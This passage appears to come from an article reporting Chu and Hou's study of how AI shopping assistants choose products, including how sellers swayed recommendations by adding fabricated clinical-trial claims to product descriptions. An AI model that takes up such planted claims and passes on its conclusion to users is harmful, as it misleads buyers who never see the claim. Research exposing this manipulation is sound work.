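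This preference mostly served to break ties, and small differences between the products were enough to offset it. In head-to-head comparisons, the models chose an invented brand half the time when its rating was only 0.075 stars higher or its price was about 7% lower. When the invented brand had clearly better specifications, they chose it about 97% of the time.

Sellers can exploit this by making their products look slightly better. Chu and Hou added claims of scientific support, including fabricated clinical trials, to an invented brand's description without changing its specifications. The brand then won 73% of the time, an effect equivalent to about 0.17 stars. Here the assistant receives the cheap talk and passes its conclusion on to a user who may never see the claim.

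The claims lost almost all their effect when every competitor made them. When one invented brand made them, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. The share was 55% when three invented brands made them and 94% when all nine did. By then the invented brands gained almost nothing from the claims, but none could safely drop them, because in these tests a brand that made no claims while its rivals did got no recommendations.
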